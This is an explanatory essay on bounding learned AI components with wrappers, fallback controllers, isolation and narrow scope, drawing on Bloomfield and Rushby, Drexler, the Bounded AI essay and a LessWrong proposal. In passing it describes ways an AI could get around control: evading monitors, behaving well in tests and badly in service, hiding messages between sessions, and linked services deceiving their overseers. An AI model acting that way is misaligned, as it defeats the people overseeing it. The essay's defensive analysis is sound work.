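# Bounded Scope and Fallback Controllers for Learned AI Agents

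## What the approach is and what it assumes

Engineers now use neural networks to control cars, aircraft and factory robots, and software firms put them in charge of office work. A neural network is a learned component, meaning that its behaviour comes from training on examples rather than from written rules that people can check line by line. Engineers can work on the component until people have good reason to trust it, or they can assume that it will sometimes fail and limit what its failures can do. Those who take the second approach give the component a narrow task, block its access to anything the task does not require, wipe its memory between jobs, and keep a simpler controller that they trust ready to take over.

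In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised June 2025), Bloomfield and Rushby call the first way the trustworthiness perspective and the second the dependability perspective. They see a spectrum between the two, and they trace the second to the older problem of using off-the-shelf software of uncertain origin in a critical system. Brooker (2026) applies the idea to agents built on language models in *Agent Safety is a Box*, whose title is a fair summary of the approach. Brooker defines such an agent as something that runs models and tools in a loop.

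### A robot arm in a wrapper

Suppose a neural network steers a robot arm that lifts boxes off a conveyor and stacks them on a pallet. Control engineers call the physical system being controlled the plant. Here the plant is the arm, its gripper, the conveyor and the boxes. The controller, in this case the network, reads the sensors and computes commands for the motors. The state is everything about the plant at a given moment that affects what happens next, such as the angles and speeds of the joints, the weight in the gripper and the positions of the boxes. The controller can also have its own state, such as a stored record of the last few camera images.

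Bloomfield and Rushby define a hazard as a circumstance with an unacceptably high risk of leading to harm. The arm swinging at full speed while a technician stands within reach is a hazard. So is a heavy box hanging over the edge of the pallet. A hazard comes before the accident, which leaves time to intervene.

In the wrapped version of this machine, the network cannot command the motors directly. It sends each proposed motion to the trusted wrapper, a small program that engineers wrote and validated by conventional methods. The wrapper checks that the motion stays inside the permitted volume and under the speed limit, and that nobody has broken the light beam around the cell. If every check passes, the wrapper forwards the motion to the motors. If any check fails, or the motion arrives late, the wrapper switches control of the arm to a fallback controller, which can only slow the joints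 along their current path and set the brakes. The safe state is the arm at rest with the brakes on and the gripper closed.

A component's authority is what it is permitted and able to cause, which is different from its capability. The network may be capable of working out a motion that throws a box across the hall, but it has no authority to carry that motion out. The wrapper limits the network's authority, as do the fence, the floor bolts and the size of the motors. A session is one bounded run. For the arm, it might begin with an order and an empty pallet and end with a full one. The wrapper then erases the network's working memory, so the next pallet starts from the same blank condition.

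Bloomfield and Rushby describe a real design of this kind. A learned controller flies an unmanned aircraft, which counts as safe as long as it stays inside a set portion of airspace (a "geofence"). A conventional navigation system checks the aircraft's position, and a conventional guidance system overrides the learned controller if the aircraft strays outside. Engineers can analyse both conventional systems without understanding the learned controller. The Simplex architecture is control engineers' general pattern for such pairings, and it adds a verified rule for when to switch between controllers.

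### Why testing alone does not settle the matter

Bounded scope and fallback controllers would be unnecessary if testing could show that the network was safe by itself. Testing can do this for modest safety targets, but usually not for the targets that dangerous machinery has to meet, because a lower permitted failure rate takes more testing to demonstrate.

Suppose a component fails on each trial with a fixed probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is then (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p after n such trials is the value that makes this chance 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for small p gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n. So 3,000 trials without a failure support the claim, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a thousand.

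For airliners, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement of fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour of operation. By the 3/n rule, showing that a system meets it takes 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The paper notes that this requirement still leaves about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and an aircraft carries many critical systems.

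Two NASA researchers published a similar argument in the same year. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, asked how long testers should expect to wait for the first failure of a system that has a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. With one copy on test the answer is about 1.1 million years. With 10,000 copies running side by side it is still 114 years, and they remark that the cost of such systems rarely allows more than ten. Nor does it help much to repair the program after each failure and extrapolate the improvement. For one program in their data, the fitted trend required the removal of 23 bugs, and the last of these alone would take about 340,000 years to show itself. (The match with the figure above is a coincidence.)

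Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion with a Bayesian argument. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t₀ hours pass without a failure, should put the chance of surviving a further t hours at t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without a failure, the system therefore has an even chance of surviving the next thousand. Even odds of surviving a further billion hours require a billion hours without a failure, which Bloomfield and Rushby convert to around 115,000 years. The 95% figure is three times as long because it gives high confidence in a bound on the failure rate, while the Bayesian figure gives only even odds on when the next failure comes.

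One way to shorten the wait is to test faster than real time. Butler and Finelli calculated that a system which takes one input a day could reach the ultra-reliable range in about 1.3 years on a test rig that processes ten inputs a second. A flight controller already takes ten inputs a second in normal service, so the same rig would save no time. Eighteen years later, Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, granted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible. The doubt is then whether the simulator matches the world and whether the test oracle (the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong) is correct. Littlewood and Strigini also denied ever having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence that people can collect about it.

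The other way is to establish confidence in the design before testing begins, which is how airliners can be certified at all. Engineers study the design until they have strong grounds to think that it contains no faults. If they are 95% confident of that, Bloomfield and Rushby explain, then n failure-free hours of testing justify an expectation of about 10n more. A feasible 10,000 hours of testing can then cover the first 100,000 hours of service, and the experience of that first year supports the next. Only this prior confidence closes a gap of several orders of magnitude, but it can be misplaced. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, describes the costly analyses behind claims of very improbable accidents as "so often wrong".

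Learned components mostly lack it. Training adjusts millions or billions of numerical weights, and Bloomfield and Rushby find no strong method to guarantee that a network which does well on its training examples will do well on similar ones. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) largely agrees. Mathematical verification covers only narrow properties and does not scale to large networks, so engineers rely on testing, which gives them only the 3/n bound. They can perhaps demonstrate a failure rate of one in a thousand or one in ten thousand, but they may need one in a billion.

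In the dependability perspective, the missing confidence comes from a wrapper and a fallback controller simple enough to assess with the old methods. Even the modest test result holds only if the test cases match what the component meets in service, in the right proportions, and if p, the chance of failure, stays constant. If p changes during a mission, Butler and Finelli note, testers must sample every stage of the mission separately, starting from the states the system could be in by then, which requires still more testing.

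### The proposal for stateless AI services

In 2023 a commenter on LessWrong, a web forum that has long discussed AI risk, combined these ideas into a single recipe for AI systems. The comment responds to *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay on Eric Drexler's 2019 report, which pictured advanced AI as a collection of bounded services. The design is modeled on the stateless microservice, a small program that handles one request and keeps nothing afterwards. Large internet companies run many of these. The recipe is an engineer's sketch and has not been tested by experiment, but it is unusually complete. It has seven elements.

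The first is short sessions. The designers break a task into the smallest subtasks they can and erase the input buffers after each. The second is a check on the inputs. The comment calls all the inputs at one moment a frame. For a robot, this could be a laser scan, six camera images, a list of tracked objects and the prompt. An autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it, processes each frame first. It reconstructs familiar frames well and strange ones badly, so a large reconstruction error marks a frame as unlike the training data. Such a frame never reaches the main model, and control passes to a trustworthy embedded system. According to the commenter, autonomous vehicles already do something similar: if the main system fails or reports low confidence, a simpler one-camera system follows the lane, and if that also fails, a basic safety microcontroller applies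 the brakes.

Third, the outer program, which people wrote and validated, has final authority. Fourth, inputs and outputs are sparse, with no spare bits in which one session could hide a message for another. Ideally, they follow a formal schema that carries the task instructions and as little as possible from earlier steps. Fifth, different base models check each other's work. The commenter suggests that two models could even alternate control of the same robot frame by frame, provided that each frame has exactly one best policy and both models can compute it. Another comment in the thread adds that the checking model should come from a different developer's lineage.

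The last two elements concern simulation. First, the inputs are sparse enough that a model should not be able to tell whether a frame came from the real world or the training simulator, so it has no cue for behaving well in tests and badly in service. Second, all training takes place in the simulator. When a robot meets something unexpected, it logs the frame, what it predicted and what happened, and a generative model turns the episode into many variants for later training.

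The commenter concludes from these elements that designers can bound the probability of an accident and show that a model is safe enough for its task. Heart surgery, for example, requires a much higher level of safety than stacking boxes. Because stopping surgery halfway may be deadlier than continuing, the commenter relies on physical limits in that case. If the surgical arms are bolted in place and their hardware is wired for one purpose, a failure can kill the patient but cannot spread through the hospital.

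### The argument in seven premises

The robot arm, the testing arithmetic and the LessWrong recipe all rest on the following chain of reasoning.

1. Engineers can cut the task down to a scope that they can test. The arm stacks boxes of known sizes in one cell, and testers can sample the situations that arise there.
2. The component is isolated. Camera images and an order go in, proposed motions come out, and it has no other channel through which to receive or affect anything.
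3. Nothing carries over between sessions, so tested error rates apply. The weights are frozen, the working memory starts blank, and the thousandth pallet is the same kind of trial as the first.
4. A trusted controller can take over in time. From every state that the wrapper allows the arm to enter, the fallback controller can still prevent the accident.
5. The system detects unfamiliar inputs, meaning inputs unlike the training data, and acts on the detection before the learned component can do harm with them.
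6. The safeguards fail independently. Whatever causes the network to err does not also blind the wrapper or disable the brakes, so engineers may multiply the failure probabilities. Two safeguards that each fail once in 10,000 demands then fail together once in 100 million.
7. A safe state exists. There is some condition, such as the arm at rest with its brakes on, in which the machine can remain without unacceptable risk.

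The conclusion is that the risk of harm has a bound, even though nobody trusts the learned component.

One can write the bound down. Let q be the probability that, in a given session, the network proposes something dangerous on a familiar input, and let s be the probability that the wrapper lets such a proposal through. Let u be the probability that an unfamiliar input turns up, and d the probability that the detector misses it. Nobody has tested the network on such inputs, so count every miss as an accident. Finally, let h be the probability that the wrapper hands over to the fallback controller, for good reason or by false alarm, and f the probability that the fallback controller then fails to reach the safe state. The probability of an accident in one session is at most

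q·s + u·d + h·f

The first term shows the gain over plain testing most clearly. About 3,000 clean sessions support a q below one in a thousand, and about 30,000 clean trials of the wrapper support an s below one in ten thousand. Their product is below one in ten million, which would take about 30 million clean sessions to show directly. (Each bound holds with 95% confidence, and both hold together with at least 90%.) Most of this reduction in testing comes from the sixth premise, independence. Strictly, s is the wrapper's failure rate on the cases the network gets wrong, which are rare and hard to collect. Independence lets engineers estimate s from the wrapper's general tests instead.

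## Limiting what a learned component is asked to do

The argument's first premise is that engineers can narrow a task to a scope they can test. A scope has at least four dimensions. The inputs are what the component may receive, such as pictures of boxes of known sizes under one hall's lighting. The actions are the outputs the wrapper may let through. The duration covers the length of a session and how far ahead the component plans. The effects are the changes in the world that the people who approve the system will accept from it.

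Engineers can enforce limits on inputs, actions and duration at the component's interface, where a program can reject an image, block a motion or end a session. The program cannot directly limit effects, which continue after the component has produced its output. For example, a robot arm can stay within every limit on speed and working volume and still build a pallet that collapses on a truck two days later. Designers therefore have to limit effects indirectly, by predicting which actions lead to which effects, and those predictions can be wrong.

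A narrower scope is easier to test because it contains fewer combinations of conditions. Suppose ten conditions in the arm's cell can each take two values, such as wet or dry boxes and full or dimmed lights. That makes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. By the 3/n rule, showing that the failure rate is below one in a thousand in every combination takes about 3,000 failure-free trials of each, or about 3.1 million in all. If the engineers fix five of the ten conditions, 32 combinations remain and 96,000 trials are enough. Testers who only want the average failure rate need 3,000 trials in either case, but their result holds only while the mix of conditions in service stays the same.

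### Limits on authority and limits on capability

The wrapper restricts from outside which actions the network can take, regardless of what the network computes. A limit on capability would instead leave the network unable to compute the harmful action.

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes several ways to limit a network's capability without understanding how it works internally. Developers can withhold information, since a network cannot use or pass on what was absent from both its training and its inputs. They can keep the network small, train it as a specialist, and restrict its computing time. They can also optimise it hard for one task while penalising it for the resources it uses, which tends to remove skills that the task does not need.

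These limits are looser than limits on authority. Drexler himself argues that a good translation system benefits from wide knowledge of history, chemistry and engineering, so a system with a narrow task may still have broad knowledge. Capability limits are also harder to confirm. Engineers can check limits on authority by reading the wrapper's code, but failing to elicit a skill from a learned component is only weak evidence that it lacks the skill.

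But limits on a model's authority depend partly on limits on its capability. In *Bounded AI might be viable*, an essay written at the research group Convergence Analysis in early 2025, Mateusz points out that monitors and filters added after training work only if the model lacks the skill to get around them. Mateusz also distinguishes the model from the joint system, which includes the model, its tools, its monitors and its human overseers. Tools can extend what a model can do and monitors can reduce it, sometimes both at once, so a test of the model alone may misrepresent the deployed system.

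### The operational design domain

Automated driving has the most developed vocabulary for scope. J3016, the standard on the terms and levels of driving automation from the engineering standards body SAE International, defines the operational design domain as the operating conditions for which a driving system or feature is specifically designed. The domain can include restrictions on weather, geography and time of day, and it can require certain road or traffic features to be present or absent. Any feature below Level 5, the highest level, may have such restrictions, while Level 5 means automated driving without them.

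In June 2023, for example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles permitted Mercedes-Benz to offer Drive Pilot, a system that drives the car while the person behind the wheel stays ready to take over. The permit covered highways in the Bay Area, the Central Valley, Los Angeles, Sacramento and San Diego, and the route from Southern California to Nevada. The system could operate only in daylight and at no more than 40 miles per hour. The permit excluded city and county streets, construction zones, heavy rain, heavy fog and flooded roads.

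Most of these conditions restrict inputs. With daylight, dry weather and divided highways, testers don't have to sample pedestrians at night, reflections from standing water or most oncoming traffic. The speed limit restricts actions. None of the conditions restricts effects beyond the safe movement of the car itself, which is reasonable for one car in slow traffic. The car or its driver must also be able to recognise the conditions, which is a separate problem, because a limit is of little use if nobody notices the car crossing it.

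### A car that must not buy coffee shops

A LessWrong commenter defending stateless AI services used a self-driving car to show how little moral understanding a bounded system needs. The car exists to earn money for its owner, and running a person over costs money in settlements and lost reputation. The controller can therefore choose whichever next action has the highest estimated future revenue minus liabilities. The commenter considers this safe as long as the controller handles one car at a time and the training simulator rigidly enforces that scope. If the controller could also buy coffee shops, and the simulator modelled the profits, the commenter thinks the same goal would become dangerous, alluding to the thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips turns the whole world into them.

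The controller has a permitted set of actions A and picks the action a that maximises R(a) − L(a), expected revenue minus expected liability. If A contains only steering, braking and accelerating during one trip, the best action is usually ordinary careful driving. If A also includes purchases and revenue is counted over years instead of minutes, the best action under the same formula is quite different. The car's safety therefore comes almost entirely from the limits on action and duration, because the objective is not safe on its own.

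Even with those limits, L counts only the harm that the owner is made to pay for. Suppose an action earns the owner $200 and does $1,000 of harm to other people, but the owner can expect to pay for only a tenth of that harm. The controller calculates an expected profit of $100 and takes the action, which leaves people $800 worse off overall. It does this within its scope, on familiar inputs and without malfunctioning.

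Small harms can also add up across many copies. The commenter gives the example of a system that releases a little toxic gas, which is tolerable from one machine but would make the planet uninhabitable if there were a billion. Testing one machine at a time would miss this. Navigation software is a milder case that already exists. It has no control over any car, and in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern observes that Google Maps and Waze only produce lists of routes. But countless drivers follow the lists, which changes the traffic, and people in Los Angeles and elsewhere have often accused such software of making it worse.

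### Designing a chip from scratch

The same commenter's other hard case is designing an integrated circuit from scratch. This is one task with a definite product, and the commenter counts it as narrow while granting that a narrow scope can still be enormous. The designing system has to account only for the chip's performance and power consumption. It can ignore reagents that leak from the factory and poison people nearby, and emissions from the power stations that supply billions of the chips. Human governments are responsible for those problems and may use other models to work on them.

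Engineering firms already divide responsibility in roughly this way, and it works fairly well where a government regulates the factory. But the narrow scope only leaves the harm for someone else to prevent. The bound for the robot arm, q·s + u·d + h·f, covers accidents that the wrapper's designers defined in advance, so it would not include a river poisoned by a factory making a correctly designed chip.

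Testing is another reason the first premise fits chip design poorly. The 3/n rule needs many trials of the same kind, and each new chip is in some respects a new kind of trial, so a thousand good phone chips are weak evidence about the first pacemaker chip. Engineers can test the product instead of the designer, by simulating the circuit and checking it against its specification. This helps with performance and power, which the specification covers, but much less with an unwanted function triggered by one rare input.

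Drexler proposes splitting tasks of this size. In his sketch of an automated design service, a conversational layer finds out what the client wants, and another layer turns the answer into a formal specification. The core then generates candidate designs, simulates them and scores them. He expects real systems to divide the work more finely, because the methods for circuits differ from those for aircraft structures or organic synthesis. No part is given the task of improving itself or steering the world at large.

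Drexler also suggests penalising the system for side effects that matter to people, so that stronger optimisation would reduce them. To set the penalties, he would draw on predictive models of human approval, trained on large bodies of text and on people's reactions to test cases. The penalty for a leaking reagent, for example, would then be only as reliable as a second learned component, whose scope engineers would also have to establish.

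### Comprehensive AI Services

The design service is an example of what Drexler calls Comprehensive AI Services. A service delivers a bounded result for some task, using bounded resources in bounded time. Translation qualifies even if the translator knows more than any human scholar, because the service takes in a text, returns a translation and stops. Some services coordinate others, and some develop new services on request. With good enough development services, the collection could take on any task. Drexler therefore treats "comprehensive" as equivalent to the "general" in artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for a system that matches or exceeds human ability in all areas.

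The proposal depends on keeping development separate from deployment. A deployed translator does not contain the tools for building translators. Self-driving cars can send their experience to a central developer, which learns from millions of miles a day and issues an upgraded version, but no car rewrites its own software on the road. Testers can therefore examine a version extensively before release, knowing that the same version will go into service. The separation also lets developers use far more computing power to build a service than the service needs to run.

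A system that combines several components is harder to keep within bounds than a single component. For example, a planning service might spend an hour writing a plan, and an execution service might read the plan and carry out its next step. Each finishes quickly, but run in a loop, they can pursue a goal for years. The plan may even include deceiving the people who might stop it, although neither service has a long-term goal. An inspector can read the plan, which is an advantage over a single opaque system, but this advantage disappears if someone optimises the plans for machines to execute and people can no longer follow them.

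Drexler concedes much of this. He sees no clear line between safe services and unsafe agents, and he warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour. He also expects advanced services to make it easier to build the self-modifying general agents he wants people to avoid, and he thinks someone will probably build them unless others actively prevent it. He claims only that people can get the practical benefits of general AI without such agents.

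### Bounded AI and its four quadrants

The Bounded AI essay supposes that people will neither slow AI down nor learn in time how to make arbitrarily powerful AI safe. Mateusz thinks the danger comes from systems that nobody can interrupt and whose impact on the world has no known limit. A Bounded AI could still have large effects, but only within a chosen domain and under constraints inside it. Its capabilities would fall in what the essay calls a Goldilocks zone, high enough to deliver much of the benefit of superintelligence but too low, in the relevant respects, to cause catastrophe.

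Mateusz describes a system by asking how far its effects can reach and how easily people can interrupt them, both inside and outside the domain. The answers fill four quadrants. One example in the essay is a laboratory assistant that searches for drug candidates and tests them in glassware or on organoids, which are small lab-grown tissues. Its safeguards fit into the quadrants roughly as follows.

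| | How far can effects reach? | Can people interrupt them? |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the laboratory | The search favours drugs similar to ones already tested, and experiments stop at organoids | A trusted human, or an automated system that is not an AI, assesses each experiment before it runs |
| Outside the laboratory | The assistant lacks the skills to persuade people or copy itself elsewhere | Long trials on animals and people come before general use, and anyone running them can stop |

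A system counts as a Bounded AI if its four answers are enough to infer that deploying it will not cause unacceptable damage. The bounds should be stronger outside the domain than inside it, because the designers control less of what happens outside. Interruption has to be more dependable when the possible effects are larger or less certain. Designers also need to understand the domain, so the essay excludes AI safety research as a whole, but not the subtasks that people can reliably check.

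Unlike an operational design domain, this explicitly accounts for effects beyond the intended setting. It runs into difficulty in what Mateusz calls high-risk domains, where the capabilities that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that do damage. For a software-writing agent, the essay lists software engineering as a required capability and the ability to deliberately introduce vulnerabilities as a forbidden one. It is hard to see how training could provide the first without the second, since a programmer who knows how to avoid a security hole generally knows how to make one. In such domains, designers fall back on limiting the agent's authority, for example by restricting its permissions and testing its code before release.

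The essay's best evidence that the zone exists is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which is very useful to biologists and poses no obvious threat by itself. Its other evidence, that some models answered doctoral-level questions but failed at tic-tac-toe, is weaker because it comes from particular models of early 2025, and Mateusz doubts that such gaps will last. The essay leaves open whether the zone exists and, if so, how large it is.

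### The objection from competition

The main objection to this family of proposals is that people may abandon bounded systems, even if they are safe, for general agents that do more. The objection is older than Drexler's report. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested that advanced AI could be a tool like Google Maps, which works out the best action and displays it instead of carrying it out as an agent would. Gwern replied that agents would win because they would be worth more money and be more intelligent.

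The economic argument uses Amdahl's law, a rule about how much faster a process becomes when only part of it speeds up. If people account for a fraction h of the time a decision takes, and the AI's share becomes k times faster, the whole decision becomes 1/(h + (1 − h)/k) times faster. When h is one half, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the speed. With the same h and k = 10, the decision takes 55% of its former time, and the person accounts for 91% of what remains. Removing the person would then make the process another eleven times faster, so the incentive to do so grows as the AI improves.

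Gwern's best historical example is "advanced chess", where people and programs play as teams. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, they mostly picked among moves the program suggested. From about 2007, human mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick, increasingly decided games. The people now mainly prepare openings.

The argument from intelligence is that an AI learns and reasons better if it can act. It can choose which data to learn from, which part of an input deserves more computation, when to run an experiment and when to consult an outside source. Gwern adds a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and do whatever the tool does. Gwern notes that the proof assumes the agent has had enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful. The proof also compares only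 performance. A buyer who needs evidence of safety has to account for the work of verifying the extra actions, which can outweigh the gain in performance.

Much of this does not apply to bounded systems. Karnofsky's tool leaves every action to a person, whereas the robot arm acts all day without human approval. Bounded scope limits which actions a component can take. An AI that chooses its own training examples, or looks more closely at one corner of an image, gets most of the benefits Gwern describes without needing authority over bank accounts. Mateusz makes a similar point about Bounded AI, which keeps agent-like abilities inside a narrow domain, but admits that this only mitigates the pressure. Users will still want the domain widened. *Tools want to become agents* describes one way that could happen. A tool asked for the best plan to reach a goal may find that the best plan is to have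 the AI itself pursue the goal as an agent.

In *Comments on CAIS* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo objects to Drexler's proposal because powerful services are hard to make safe one by one, and weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent. He argues that many tasks do not divide cleanly. While writing his comments, he had to keep revising his overall impression of Drexler's ideas, and he does not see how separate services for understanding and for writing would have shared that work. A unified system may well contain modules, but modules that training discovers will tend to outperform those whose roles people have to specify and understand. Many services would also need the same basic faculties, so merging them would be efficient. Finally, an overseer with broad knowledge and long-term plans would have to combine the services for new tasks, and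 Ngo suspects that it would be dangerous if it had goals.

Drexler's position on merging is that broad competence is best built from focused parts, which developers can train and test separately and reuse elsewhere. He separates tactical from strategic decisions when discussing the pressure to remove people. He grants that speed will favour AI control in missile defence or high-frequency trading, but argues that strategy leaves more time, and that an AI able to make an excellent decision could as easily offer a person several excellent options. Ngo expects human chief executives to become superfluous anyway, once they can no longer improve on the AI's advice. The chess history supports Ngo here, though much of an executive's work is deciding what counts as success, which is already agreed in chess.

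The disagreement about merging may be about timing. One intermediate view is that a single system trained end to end beats a structured one on a given task once data, computing power and model size pass some threshold, which is higher for harder tasks. Structured systems would then always do the hardest current tasks, while unified systems would keep replacing them on the tasks of a few years before. Even people who hold this view tend to grant that structured systems cope better with conditions unlike their training, which is the property that matters most for safety.

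Gwern's essay has held up well as a forecast of what companies would build. The leading laboratories now work hard to make their models act as agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that agents make business sense and users want them.

### How large the advantage would have to be

In the LessWrong thread, the commenter defending stateless services faced the objection that limiting one's own AI does nothing about a rival who builds an unlimited one. The commenter replied by comparing what each approach achieves with the same resources, using a ratio b for the advantage of one unified, long-running system over many isolated ones. If b is close to 1, isolated systems can compete. The commenter guesses that b is below 2, reasoning that the design of any machine runs into diminishing returns and that revolutionary technologies need large investments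 before they pay off. The commenter acknowledges that this is a guess, and nothing in the thread measures b.

If b is 10, the people who use isolated systems need at least ten times the resources of those who do not. Their share of all resources must be at least b/(1 + b), which is 67% when b is 2 and 91% when b is 10. They also have to keep that share while the other side grows. The commenter accepts that the cautious side would therefore have to go to war before a rival pulled too far ahead. If the advantage is too large even for that, the only option proposed in the thread is a pause in AI development to gain time.

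The calculation assumes that doubling the resources doubles the results. If results grow only with the square root of resources, the cautious side needs b² times as many resources, which is 4 times as many when b is 2 and 100 times as many when b is 10. The commenter cites diminishing returns as a reason to expect a small b, but they also increase the resources needed to offset any given b.

For ordinary commercial work, b is not even a single number. Suppose a fixed sequence of steps written by engineers completes 60% of a set of tasks at $1 an attempt, and a free-running agent built on the same model completes 75% at $3. The fixed sequence costs about $1.67 per completed task and the agent costs $4. If each completed task is worth v dollars, the agent is still the better purchase when 0.75v − 3 is greater than 0.6v − 1, or when v is above about $13. These figures are invented, but they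 show why a real comparison has to report cost and success together. They also suggest that businesses will keep bounded designs for cheap, repetitive work and use general agents where a success is worth a lot. Expensive failures favor the fixed sequence. If each failed attempt by the agent did $20 of damage and a failure of the fixed sequence did none, the agent's average cost would rise by $5 per attempt, and v would have to exceed about $47.

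All of this concerns whether people will choose bounded systems, not whether those systems are safe once chosen. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* adds that anyone who learns to build a safe general agent can probably build an unsafe one by the same methods, so the danger from reckless builders counts against every approach to AI safety about equally. A hospital or an aviation regulator can also refuse the general agent. Gwern grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or even stop the adoption of agents in some places, though he expects the pressure to remain. In those places, meeting a safety requirement means giving up a twofold or even tenfold advantage, and airlines have accepted tradeoffs of that kind for decades.

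## Isolating the component and narrowing its inputs and outputs

A limit on scope works only if the component cannot get around it. Suppose the robot arm's network and its trusted wrapper run on the same computer, and a bug in the network's software overwrites the wrapper's speed limit. The wrapper would then check every motion against the wrong limit. The argument's second premise rules this out by requiring isolation, which means the component can receive and affect only what its defined interface allows.

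Isolation took almost no extra work when every function had its own computer. *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures* (Rushby, 1999) describes airliners with separate computers for the autopilot, the autothrottle (which controls engine thrust) and other functions, adding up to as many as 50 processors on a large aircraft. Faults rarely spread because the computers shared so little. But the hardware was expensive, heavy and hard to maintain, so designers began to run several functions on one shared machine, which meant they had to build separation between the functions into that machine.

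### Freedom from interference

ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls this separation freedom from interference. Haworth (2017), in *A question about ISO26262*, quotes the 2011 definition, which in effect requires that no failure of one element cause another to fail in a way that could violate a safety requirement. The property is directional. As TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021) explains, one element is free from interference by a second if no failure of the second can make the first fail. The arm's wrapper needs this protection from the network, but the network doesn't need it from the wrapper, whose job is to interrupt the network.

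The standard rates safety-related software from A to D, with D the strictest. According to AUTOSAR (2024), a partnership that publishes a common software architecture for cars, when programs with different ratings share a computer, engineers must either develop all of them to the highest rating or ensure that the lower-rated ones cannot interfere with the higher-rated ones. Only the second option is realistic for a large neural network, because engineers cannot verify one to the strictest rating.

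The first kind of interference is through memory. Engineers assign each program its own region, and a circuit called a memory protection unit compares every access with a table of permitted regions. Only the most privileged software can change the table. If the network's program tries to write into the wrapper's region, the circuit blocks the write and alerts the operating system, which might shut the program down. AUTOSAR warns that a protection unit built into one processor core checks only that core, so other cores and devices that access memory directly can bypass it. Neural networks often run on accelerator chips with their own path to memory, so these chips need separate protection.

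Programs can also interfere by taking each other's processor time. Suppose the arm's computer repeats a cycle of 10 milliseconds and gives the network 6, the wrapper 2 and the fallback controller 1, with 1 to spare. If the network has not finished after 6 milliseconds, the operating system suspends it and the wrapper starts on time. AUTOSAR's operating system limits how long each task runs, how long it may hold a shared resource, and how soon it may start again. It uses these limits rather than simply looking for missed deadlines because a task that misses its deadline may have been delayed by another task that ran too long.

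AUTOSAR's two remaining groups of faults concern execution, such as a program that gets stuck, and the exchange of information. The usual remedy for the second group is to attach a checksum and a counter to each message so the receiver can detect corrupted, missing or repeated messages.

Freedom from interference covers only failures that spread from one element to another. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018) separately defines common-cause failures, in which a single event or root cause directly disables several elements. For example, a power surge could destroy the processors of both the network and the wrapper even if the two were perfectly isolated. Isolation also becomes harder as computers become more complex. *Freedom from Interference Challenges for Adaptive Autosar Based Platform* (2025) describes significant difficulties on AUTOSAR's newer platform, which is meant for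 the powerful computers that automated driving needs.

### Partitioning on aircraft

Avionics engineers call the same idea partitioning, and Rushby divides it into two requirements. Spatial partitioning means software in one partition cannot change another partition's code or private data, or command its private devices. Temporal partitioning means software in one partition cannot affect the service another partition gets from shared resources, including the speed, timing and duration of that other partition's access.

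As a benchmark, Rushby proposes that a shared computer should contain faults as well as a set of separate computers joined only by dedicated lines. He also gives a version that is easier to test: the behaviour and performance of software in one partition must not depend on the software in the others. Let w(x, n) be what the wrapper does, and when, if it receives the permitted messages x while the network does n. Isolation then requires

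w(x, n) = w(x, n′)

for every x and every pair of network behaviours n and n′. (Rushby notes that his wording needs a qualification for partitions that are meant to communicate, which x supplies here.) If the condition holds, engineers can test the wrapper with the network's partition empty and rely on the results after they install the network.

Rushby recommends partitioning even between programs that engineers have verified to the same high level. Showing that a program has no unintended effects is generally much harder than showing that it does its own job. A program may overwrite another program's memory while still working normally, so tests of the first program can miss the fault. Rushby attributes the loss of the Phobos 1 spacecraft to a keyboard buffer that overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

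ARINC 653, an aviation standard, defines the interface between partitioned applications and the operating system beneath them. Rapita Systems quotes a warning that complying with the standard does not assure robust partitioning, so engineers still have to analyse the particular computer. *A Formal Model of Partitioning for Integrated Modular Avionics* describes one method, which expresses the partitioning requirements in the language of a proof-checking program, and tries it on three candidate designs.

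The protection hardware can fail too. Radiation can flip a bit in a table that translates memory addresses, and one partition may then systematically write into another's memory. Rushby would prefer a unit that only checks addresses, so that a violation requires two faults, or one that checks them against hardwired values.

### Watchdogs and physical limits

A watchdog timer is a hardware counter that resets the processor when it runs out. Working software restarts the count at regular intervals, so a reset happens only if the software hangs. AUTOSAR adds checkpoints inside the program and monitors whether the program passes them often enough, at the right intervals and in a permitted order.

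Watchdogs act late and catch only some faults. With a timeout of 100 milliseconds, an arm moving at 2 metres a second can travel 20 centimetres before the reset begins. AUTOSAR warns that a check on the time between two checkpoints misses a program that never reaches the second one, because the check runs only when the program arrives there. A program that passes every checkpoint on time can still compute the wrong motion.

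Physical limits hold whatever the software does. If the bolted surgical arm from the proposal for stateless services has a reach of 80 centimetres, it cannot touch someone two metres away. The LessWrong commenter who made that proposal favours simple barriers like this one, and compares a software check on a nuclear weapon with a removable plug, which is easier to trust because it leaves gaps in the firing circuits when taken out.

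But the bolts don't limit what the arm's computer can send over a network. If it can send commands to other machines in the hospital, a fault in its software can do damage far beyond 80 centimetres.

### Narrow interfaces

Even a perfectly isolated component has to receive a task and return a result, so its interface remains a path for harm. Designers can narrow that path with a schema, which fixes the fields in a message and the values each field can take.

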